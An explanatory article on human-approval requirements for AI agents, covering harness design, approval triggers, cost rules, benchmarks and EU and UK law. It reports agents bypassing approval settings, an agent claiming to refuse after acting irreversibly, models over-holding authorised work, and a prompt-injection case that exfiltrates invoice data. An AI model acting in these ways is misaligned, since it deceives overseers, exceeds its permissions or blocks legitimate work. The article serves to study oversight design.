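# Who decides which AI agent actions need human approval: laws, cultures and individual preferences

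## What is an approval requirement, and who can set one?

An approval requirement is a rule that an AI agent may not take a given action until a specified kind of person has agreed to it. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal someone has set. It may search files, update a database, send an email or pay a bill, and it usually works out the order of the steps itself. An agent's mistake may have changed something before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does little harm if the reader ignores it. In February 2025 Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31 of a newspaper columnist's money on a dozen eggs. AARP, the American organisation for older people, recalled the episode in an article on a later OpenAI agent, which asks for permission before it makes a purchase or sends an email.

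AI agents have much the same parts however they are defined. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists a language model that plans, written instructions, a memory, tools that reach other systems, and controls on what the agent may do. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the software around the model the "harness". It feeds the model information, handles its credentials and passes on its requests. A deployer (the organisation that puts an agent to use) can write an approval requirement into the agent's instructions, such as "ask before you delete anything", but the requirement works best as part of the harness. IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding system where possible, because a model may lose track of an instruction and an attacker may get round it.

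Suppose a company has given an agent access to its recruitment system, payment account, customer database and mailbox. The agent is about to reject a job applicant, pay €400 to a supplier the company has never used, permanently delete old customer records, and email a customer an apology that admits the company was at fault. Which of these actions should wait for human approval, and who should give it?

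### What happens when an agent pauses

An agent acts through tool calls, short structured messages in which the model names an operation and fills in the details. To pay the supplier, the message would contain "send payment", an account number, €400 and an invoice reference. It has no effect until the harness passes it to the payment software, and a person can step in before then. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Some agents instead work a screen with mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Zhu and Cai point out that the meaning of a click depends on the window layout, the timing and the hidden state of the application. A reviewer who sees only the click therefore learns little about its effect.

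OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a manual page for developers, gives the example of an agent that can cancel customers' orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the harness records an interruption instead of running it and saves the state of the run. Once someone approves or rejects the call, the same run continues from where it stopped, even if that is hours later. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which the harness saves the tool's name, all its parameters and a risk assessment, and after approval resumes from exactly that copy. A finance manager who approves a €400 payment to one account can therefore be sure that the agent will not send €4,000 to another. If the manager refuses, the agent receives the reasons, and it may have done other work in the meantime.

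Approval prompts vary in how much they tell the approver. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them pause for approval during a task. The simplest prompts amount to "Allow this action?" Many coding agents show the raw command, which is of little help to most people who aren't programmers. Others explain the risk or show the changes to a file line by line. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent and one of IMDA's case studies, explains complex commands in plain language. Before a database backup, it tells the user that it will copy and compress the data and leave the original unchanged. IMDA generally advises keeping the request short but including the risk. If the prompt for the €400 payment gave only the amount, it would leave out the most important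 fact, which is that the company has never paid this account.

The simplest approval request takes a yes or no answer. According to Wang and colleagues, the most common version in real products also saves the answer, usually through a button labelled "always allow". Pressing it approves the current action and removes the need for approval from later actions of the same kind. Some tools let the approver edit the details before agreeing, and IMDA suggests that organisations could require a written justification for high-risk actions.

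An approval requirement also needs a rule for what happens when no one responds. For agents that do security testing, OpenAI advises developers to record each decision and its outcome, and to block the action if the review times out. IMDA likewise recommends refusing by default when human supervisors can't be reached.

### Trigger, approver and timing

An approval requirement has to specify what condition makes approval necessary, who gives it, and whether they do so before or after the agent acts.

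The condition that triggers approval can be an amount, a type of action or an effect on a person, and small differences in wording matter. "Payments above €500" lets the €400 payment through, while "first payment to a new supplier" stops it. "All outgoing email" catches the apology along with every delivery notice the agent sends. "Emails that admit fault" would catch only the apology, but recognising an admission of fault requires a judgement about meaning, which a simple filter will sometimes get wrong. Wang and colleagues also found products that pause when an action would reach outside a sealed-off workspace, when it matches a list of dangerous commands, or when the software estimates that the risk is high.

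The approver is the person whose agreement the rule requires, often whoever gave the agent its task. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a service for running scientific computations, users confirm each workflow before their agent submits it. That makes sense when the user understands the work and would bear the consequences of a mistake. It makes less sense for the apology, because an employee who handles complaints may have no authority to accept liability for the company. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* sends each request to an approver designated by the tool's permission policy, so the apology could go to a manager or a lawyer. Not every system requires a human approver. OpenAI's manual allows "a person or policy" to approve, and its sample code approves every pending call in a loop without any review, presumably as a stand-in for a real reviewer.

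The timing of human review depends largely on an action's reversibility, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo it. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, lets its agent reset employees' passwords without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer checks a sample of the agent's work every two weeks. A wrong reset is easy to fix, so a late check is still useful. If an agent permanently deletes customer records, a late check can identify what was lost but can't recover it.

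*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an intermediate option in which the agent announces an action and gives the user a brief window, 30 seconds in its example, to cancel it. This would suit a routine email, provided the user is at the screen.

### Decisions about people, and review after the fact

Rejecting the applicant differs in kind from the other three actions because it is a decision about a person who neither chose the agent nor gave it any instructions. The company loses money if the €400 goes to a fraudster, but it accepted that risk when it connected the agent to its payment account. If the agent misreads an unusual career history, the applicant bears the loss. For this reason, Zhu and Cai distinguish affected people from the user who delegates a task, and argue that affected people need their own ways to be notified, object and seek a remedy.

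The categories can overlap. Deleting customer records is an action on data, but it could also destroy the proof of purchase somebody needs for a warranty claim.

Requiring approval beforehand is one way to protect the applicant. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. Its product shows recruiters a matching score and the reasons for each ranking. How much this protects an applicant near the bottom of the ranking depends on whether the recruiter reads that far down.

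The other way is review after the fact, where a person has a right to have a human reconsider a decision that already stands. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people this right for some decisions that software makes alone. The fortnightly audit at Dayos is different, because the company runs it for its own purposes on a sample it picks. A right to review belongs to the applicant and usually has no effect until the applicant uses it, so the applicant has to know that software made the decision and object while the job is still open.

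### Degrees of human involvement

People often describe an agent by how much it does alone. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of autonomy, which the table applies to two of the example agent's actions.

| Degree in IMDA's framework | When a human must approve | The €400 payment | Deleting the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | Waits | Waits |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment | Waits | Waits |
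| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount | Goes through, unless the limit is below €400 | Waits, if the deployer counts it as critical |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions later | Goes through | Goes through |

In the second degree the human can also pause the agent or take over its work at any time.

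*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which IMDA refers to here, defines five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Singapore's version omits the consultant, a user who gives feedback and direction but may have no way to take over the work. The paper mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability, so an agent's competence alone doesn't determine how often it should stop. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

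A single degree of approval rarely fits everything an agent does. At *PegasusAI Studio*, the agent reads logs and documentation freely. In the mode that relies on user approval, it also edits files inside the user's own project without a prompt. Changes elsewhere in the user's home directory always require approval. The developers added this rule because an unprompted edit there could alter the agent's own permissions.

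Both scales also describe what the user does. The job applicant is not a user, and has no place on either of them.

### Who can set a trigger

At least seven kinds of party can decide that an agent must stop, and they do so for different reasons.

- Legislators can put a trigger into law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) provides that, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition on camera footage, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.
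- Sector supervisors have rules that predate agents and apply to them anyway. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, requires a senior licensed employee to approve most advertising to ordinary investors before a firm uses it, whoever or whatever drafted it.
- Developers build triggers into their products. Work, the agent that Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes, stops before anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes in an external system. That would probably catch all four of the example agent's actions.
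- Deployers adjust what the developer supplies. OpenAI lets the administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace choose between settings such as "always ask", "allow read actions" and "allow low-risk actions". Under OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change data need human approval by default, but the employee who builds an agent can configure this differently.
- Users add their own. Feng and colleagues imagine a user who tells a research agent in advance to stop at every login screen.
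- Banks and platforms that an agent deals with can impose terms from outside. eBay's conditions from 20 February 2026, which PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* reported, forbid automated systems that try to place orders without human review, unless eBay permits it.
- The agent can stop on its own judgement. In data from Anthropic that The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised, the coding agent Claude Code paused to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. Many of those questions may have been requests for information, which is a weaker thing than a request for permission. Feng and colleagues also doubt that an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential.

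Several of these parties can set approval requirements within one product. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers an agent that operates a web browser. Users pick one of three modes, from approving each action to skipping approvals altogether, and a company's administrators can restrict the agent to listed websites. In every mode, Anthropic requires the agent to get explicit permission before changing its permission settings or entering sensitive information into a website. Anthropic also prohibits purchases, other financial transactions and permanent deletions, so the agent could not make the €400 payment or delete the records even if the company's board approved.

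Developers also choose the default setting. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code on most of its paid plans from manual review to a mode that interrupts users less (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Users can switch back, but anyone who never changes the setting works under the trigger that Anthropic chose.

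## Why does an approval mechanism not settle when approval is needed?

A company can install all the approval mechanisms described so far and still not know whether its agent should stop before paying a new supplier €400. Which actions need approval is a separate question, as a formal design shows.

### One payment under two policies

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a checkpoint that sits between an agent and its tools. Software first rewrites each proposed action in a standard form, so that two differently worded requests for the same operation count as one. An authorisation function then takes the action (A), the company's policy (P) and the current state of the system (S), and returns one of three answers:

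B(A, P, S) → permit, defer or deny

The action runs only if the function returns "permit". "Deny" is final, while "defer" suspends the action until something changes. Human approval plays a role only after a "defer". The approval becomes part of the state S and the function runs again, so the action still needs a "permit" before it can run.

Suppose the company's policy permits any payment up to €500 as long as the month's total stays below €10,000. The agent proposes the €400 payment, the state shows €6,200 spent so far, and the function returns "permit". The payment goes through without anyone reviewing it. Now suppose the policy instead requires a finance manager to approve any payment to an account the company has never paid. The action and the state are the same, but the function returns "defer" because the account is new. The manager checks the invoice and approves the payment, the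 approval is added to the state, and the function returns "permit" on its second run. If the company has no policy, the function returns "deny".

The function does not favour either of these policies, and Fatmi explicitly leaves their content out of the design. The design is useful because it applies any policy, careful or careless, consistently and resists evasion. The same three inputs always produce the same answer, and in Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to bypass the checkpoint by calling a tool directly failed.

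*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 systems for setting an individual user's permissions, gives a reason to doubt that a better product could come with the right policy built in. Suppose a product lets agents send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule is too strict for a user who books through a specialist travel service, and too loose for another user of the same product who never wants to share a passport number.

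### What an expected-cost rule can settle

One way to choose a policy is to compare what a review costs with what it saves. The following rule is only an illustration. The agent should ask when

q × p × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, q is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c is the cost of asking. If the agent doesn't ask, the company expects to lose p × L. If it does ask, the company pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost (1 − q) × p × L on average. The difference between the two losses is q × p × L, so asking pays when that exceeds c.

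Suppose 2% of payments to new suppliers are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each request takes €3 of an assistant's time. Reviewing a €400 payment then saves 0.8 × 0.02 × €400 = €6.40 on average, which is more than €3, so the agent should ask. If the only available approver is a director whose time costs €10 per request, the agent should go ahead without asking. For a €4,000 payment, the average saving rises to €64, so the agent should ask even the director. Under these assumptions, the agent should ask the assistant about payments above €187.50 and the director about payments above €625.

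Horvitz's early work used expected utility for single decisions. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to tasks with many steps, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Its model compares the time a user spends checking with the time it takes to find an error later and redo the work. In one worked example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and a higher chance on each of the remaining three. Once the user has verified the first step, the model schedules checks after the second and third, and then none until the end. In an experiment with 48 people, 39 preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time with them.

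The model counts only the user's time, though, and it assumes that output is clearly either correct or incorrect. That distinction was sometimes unclear in the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues. For example, an agent might book a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, which was hard to call an error.

The simple rule has the same difficulty, since some of its inputs are facts and others are judgements. The company can estimate p by auditing past payments, and q by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Most of c is wages. But L depends on whose losses count and how much. For the payment, L is roughly the €400. For the deleted records, the company must decide whether to count a customer's lost warranty claim. For the rejected applicant, someone has to put a monetary value on the lost job. Even p involves a judgement in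 this case, because whether a rejection was wrong depends on a view of who deserved an interview. Multiplying probability by loss is also a choice, because it treats a 2% chance of losing €4,000 as no worse than a certain loss of €80, and a business short of cash might reasonably consider it worse.

A right to a human decision doesn't fit the formula. Suppose the recruitment software becomes so accurate that p is one in 100,000, or human reviewers catch none of its remaining errors, so that q is zero. Under the formula, the software would no longer need to ask, but anyone with a right to a human decision would still have it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also sets no level of accuracy above which its double check on face-recognition matches lapses. Representing such a right with an enormous L would make q × p × L exceed c whenever p and q are above zero, however small they are, so the formula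 could no longer be used to weigh the benefit of asking against c.

*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) makes this point with a short proof. A scoring system adds up weighted signals and allows an action if the total reaches a threshold. A decision that fails one required condition can still reach the threshold if it does very well on everything else, and no choice of weights reliably prevents this unless the failed condition becomes a veto. In Lavi's example, a platform suspends an account because the signs of abuse are strong, although it lacks the context to rule out a compromised device. The result is nearly true by definition, and Lavi leaves each field to decide which conditions deserve a veto. People who value human decisions only because humans catch mistakes don't need a veto. They can keep using the formula, and should be willing to drop the requirement for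 a human decision if q falls far enough.

### "Irreversible" and "high-stakes"

Many frameworks use general criteria instead of numbers. For example, an agent must ask before doing anything irreversible or high-stakes. These criteria are sensible, but they don't settle which of the example agent's four actions need approval, because each can be read as irreversible. The company won't get a mistaken €400 payment back if the supplier is a fraudster. It can correct its apology, but the customer keeps the first email. Deleted records are gone unless a backup is kept for another month. The company can reconsider the applicant only until someone else takes the job. "High-stakes" is also unclear because it doesn't specify whose stakes count.

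In one benchmark, models given the same instructions differed widely in how often they held authorised actions for review. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 workplace scenarios in which a language model sees a proposed action and the available evidence, and must either proceed or hold for review. The instructions told every model to ask only about materially risky actions and listed what made an action risky, such as being destructive, sensitive, costly or hard to undo. Across 30 configurations of models available in June 2026, the share of properly authorised actions wrongly held ranged from about 11% to 80%. The top figure comes from a very small model and may reflect limited ability more than a different interpretation of the instructions. Strong models also differed. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.8 held 20% of these actions and Gemini 3.1 Pro held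 41%.

"Wrongly" here means contrary to the labels that the benchmark's owners assigned. When three other people judged the scenarios, their majority agreed with the owners 87.7% of the time, so about one scenario in eight is in dispute. The models held 28.1% of authorised actions unnecessarily according to the owners' labels, and 41.1% according to the raters' labels. In one scenario, an agent is about to raise a customer's credit limit after signed fairness checks. The owners labelled the correct response as proceeding, but all 30 configurations held. Serdar and Mertayak concede that two of their credit and hiring scenarios may leave ordinary business preconditions unstated, so the models may have been right to hold in those cases.

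### Letting the agent judge when to ask

If written criteria need interpretation, perhaps the agent could learn to interpret them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies this with a model from game theory. At each step, the agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"). At the same time, the human either lets things run ("trust") or pays attention ("oversee"). The human can change or stop the agent's proposed action only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

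In the main version, both players receive the same reward. They lose a large amount if an unsafe action goes ahead, a small amount each time the agent asks, and another small amount each time the human oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe way of playing exists, there is one that never takes an unsafe action and uses as little oversight as safety allows. A more general theorem covers players with different rewards. If a shared quantity tracks both players' gains and the human doesn't benefit simply from being asked, then the human can't lose when the agent gains by acting instead of asking. This is nearly automatic with identical rewards, because whatever benefits one player benefits the other.

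They then trained two copies of a language model to play the game on 144 office and household tasks. In one task, a user giving a party wants the agent to open a smart lock for everyone invited by email. The request doesn't specify which emails count as invitations or when access should end. The expected score is about +21 for an agent that asks at these two points, −32 for one that never asks, and about −18 for one that asks at every step. After training, the agent asked at about 99% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

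This is a good result for learning when to ask, once somebody has defined what is risky. In the theory, the designer supplies the list of unsafe actions. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 marked the risky steps using the benchmark's notes on possible harms, and the "human" was the second copy of the language model. The designers also set the penalty for asking at a level that would make selective asking the best strategy. Changing such penalties can change how often an agent asks. In a simpler test, an agent crossing a grid with patches of lava learned to ask on about 28% of steps when the penalties for asking and overseeing were equal. When Overman and Bayati lowered the agent's penalty for asking and raised the human's penalty for overseeing, it asked on about 40%. The penalties play the same role as L and c in the expected-cost rule, and someone still has to choose them. The job applicant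 isn't a player in this game, so a loss to the applicant counts only if the designer includes it.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, address the narrower question of what an agent should do when it doesn't know what the user wants. They say it should act if one option is acceptable under every preference the user might have, and should ask when each preference can be met but no single option suits them all. Suppose the finance manager might want invoices paid either immediately or on the due date. If an invoice is due today, paying it now satisfies both preferences, so the agent doesn't need to ask which the manager prefers. The rule doesn't determine whether the payment needs the manager's permission, even when it fits what the manager wants.

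Agents also apply their judgement unreliably. *AgentAbstain* (2026) records agents committing an irreversible action and then claiming to have refused. And an agent's judgement can override a trigger that the user believes is fixed. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and Claude created an email draft without asking. It said their instruction had implied permission. A draft does little harm, but the only setting that would have prevented this was to block the tool.

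### Approving every step

Requiring approval for every action is burdensome, and it fails when harmless-looking steps add up to something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoice rows that the agent copied several steps earlier.

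The example company could run into this without any attacker. One manager approves deleting old customer records in the morning, and another approves the apology in the afternoon. If the deleted records included that customer's order history, the company has admitted fault and destroyed the evidence about whether it was at fault.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval prompt would help. They assigned 80 volunteers evenly to four approval screens, and each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's consequence, stating, for example, that an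 attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

| Approval screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

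Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. The further gain from arranging it is uncertain: 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. The volunteers came from social media, and real approvers would rarely face a queue in which half the requests are forbidden. But the plainest screen resembles many real prompts, and its reviewers caught only 45% of the violations. At that rate (q = 0.45), the expected saving on the €400 payment falls from €6.40 to €3.60, barely more than the €3 it costs to ask.

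The study also tested software that traces which files derive from which data and can block an action by itself. With blocking switched on, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, while each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But the software worked by comparing each consequence with the user's stated restriction. Without that comparison, it found 30 instead of 69 of the 80 violations that had built up over several steps, and its false alarms tripled. Someone had to specify "summary totals only" before the software or a reviewer could recognise the breach.

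### Clear cases and safe defaults

Someone who runs agents might answer that all this matters only in borderline cases, because people largely agree about the extreme ones. An agent should stop for approval before it deletes the only copy of a customer database, but not before it reads a public web page. For everything in between, the company can set a safe default, such as holding any action that no rule covers, and refine it later.

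The evidence supports much of this reply. In the tests by Serdar and Mertayak, models made the right choice 98.5% of the time in scenarios based on well-known public failures, and at least 99.5% of the time in simple control cases. They let through only 1.0% of the unsafe actions they should have held. If the worst outcomes are also the easiest for people and models to recognise, a rough trigger may prevent most of the serious damage, and a company can write such a trigger without a theory of value.

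Defaults have drawbacks, however. The same models held more than a quarter of the work they should have let through. When Hossain and colleagues gave their blocking software incomplete records and set it to stop every uncertain action, the agent finished only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. Waiting by default is also safe only if the delay is harmless, which is doubtful for a customer who wants an answer to a complaint.

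For the example agent, a cautious default works well for the permanent deletion, where a day's delay does almost no harm. It is tolerable for the €400 payment because the sums are small either way. The apology is harder because delay and haste can both make the dispute worse. The default is least dependable for the job applicant, because the company saves money by loosening it while the applicant suffers the resulting errors. This is one reason some legislatures have not left that choice to the company.

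## Which decisions must involve a human under European and British law?

European law restricted decisions by software before companies began to use AI agents. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but most don't apply until December 2027. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced Article 22 with a looser rule.

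### The elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that produce legal effects for them or affect them in a "similarly significant" way. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the text.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". Rejecting a job applicant is clearly a decision, but most of an agent's intermediate steps, such as opening a CV or looking up a university, are not, even though they may influence one.

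Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a rejection can still count as "solely" automated even if an employee clicks "confirm" on it. Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers the relevant data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) describes a dispute in which four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part.

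A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, as when an authority refuses a benefit. A "similarly significant" effect is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. An agent that rejects a job applicant by itself is very close to the second example.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) examines the arguments for both readings. If people only have a right to object, an agent's rejection stands until the applicant complains, whereas under a prohibition the company breaks the law as soon as its agent rejects someone without a valid exception. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Article 22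 is a prohibition, in the SCHUFA judgment discussed below.

A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment, because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. An employer would more likely argue that automation is necessary to enter into an employment contract. The 2018 guidelines accept that argument for a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically draw up a shortlist without filtering them first. An employer with 30 applicants would struggle to justify automation this way. If the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

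Even when an exception applies, the company must protect the applicant. If it relies on contract or consent, the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a specific law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

So a company has two lawful ways to reject the applicant. A recruiter can properly consider the application before the rejection goes out, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply. Or the agent can reject the applicant under one of the exceptions, as long as a human reconsiders the case if the applicant asks. Article 22 doesn't require human approval beforehand, but it gives companies without a valid exception a strong reason to require it.

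### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to meet payment commitments. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the weights it gave to different facts as a trade secret. OQ complained without success to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, then went to court in Wiesbaden.

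The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender decided. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that the calculation was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

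The judges relied partly on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain the logic behind it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain.

After this judgment, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by placing an employee at the end of the process. The company that produces the score may also need its own exception, even if it never deals with the borrower. SCHUFA had no loan contract with OQ, so the case depended partly on whether German law authorised the scoring. The CJEU sent that question back to the court in Wiesbaden, as the law firm Michalsons noted.

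The ruling concerned credit agencies, but its reasoning would also apply to recruitment software. Suppose a vendor's agent scores 300 applicants and the employer's recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The other 280 applicants are rejected without anyone considering them individually, so the vendor's score probably counts as the decision. The score probably wouldn't count as the decision if the recruiter read all 300 applications and often departed from the ranking.

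The judgment doesn't specify how often a reviewer must disagree, and the rate of disagreement would be an imperfect test. A recruiter who accepts 98% of an agent's recommendations may have read every application carefully and found that the agent is usually right, or may not have read any of them. To tell which, a company would need other evidence, such as how long the recruiter spends on each application or how many planted errors they catch.

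A later CJEU ruling made automated decisions easier to challenge. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in the assessment, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A rejected job applicant could use the same right to find out why an agent gave them a low score.

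### Has the digital omnibus changed Article 22?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's limits on automated decisions as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The EU had not adopted the change as of early December 2026. At present, a company that claims automation is necessary for a contract may face the objection that a human could have made the decision. According to the Irish law firm Philip Lee, the proposal would let the company automate such a decision even if a human could make it.

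The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, first dropped this idea and then restored it in a milder form. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus* a first compromise that left Article 22 unchanged. The next compromise, which the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explained in April, kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but clarified the exception for contracts. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, took the same approach. According to its preamble, a company may automate the decision even if a human could also make it, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

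The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament were to start once its members had settled their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The rule described above remains in force until the governments and the Parliament agree on a text.

If the June wording became law, the employer with 30 applicants would have a better argument, since it would no longer matter that a recruiter could easily have read the applications. The employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract. The applicant would also keep the right to human intervention, which is in the third paragraph of Article 22, because the Commission proposed to rewrite only the first two.

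### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. Article 6 sets out two high-risk categories. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check under other EU law, such as certain medical devices. The second covers uses listed in Annex III under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment heading includes systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Euronews (2025) gave analysing CVs and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses.

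A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only converts CVs into a standard format. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things like performance or reliability. An agent that ranks applicants profiles them, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, stops applying once a human is meaningfully involved.

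Classification by purpose is awkward for general-purpose agents because the same agent can rank applicants and pay invoices. Article 25 partly deals with this by providing that a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its "provider", the Act's term for the party with the main design duties. The example company could therefore take on a developer's obligations just by writing new instructions for its agent.

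### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
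- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Nearly all of these requirements concern what the overseer is able to do, and none states when the overseer must approve an action. An agent could reject 500 applicants overnight and still comply with Article 14 if a trained employee could monitor, override and stop it. In Fatmi's terms, the Act requires a way to stop or reverse the system but doesn't specify which actions should return "defer".

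There is a reasonable case for leaving this open, because no single rule for when a human must approve a decision would suit every use in Annex III. The list covers exam marking, border control and ambulance dispatch, where a patient could die waiting for approval. Article 14 therefore ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The drawback for the job applicant is that a system can comply with the Act without any human reading their application.

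By contrast, Article 14(5) is a complete approval requirement, with a trigger, approvers and a time. When face recognition or another remote biometric identification system finds a match, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must check it before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

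Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, goes further for people who find work through apps such as Uber. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) describes the directive's own rules on human oversight and on the review of automated decisions. Under Article 10 of the directive, a human must make every decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a driver who relies on this rule doesn't have to show that the decision was fully automated in the sense of Article 22 of the GDPR. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

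### When the AI Act's rules apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), a separate omnibus law on AI, amended the Act shortly before that date. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

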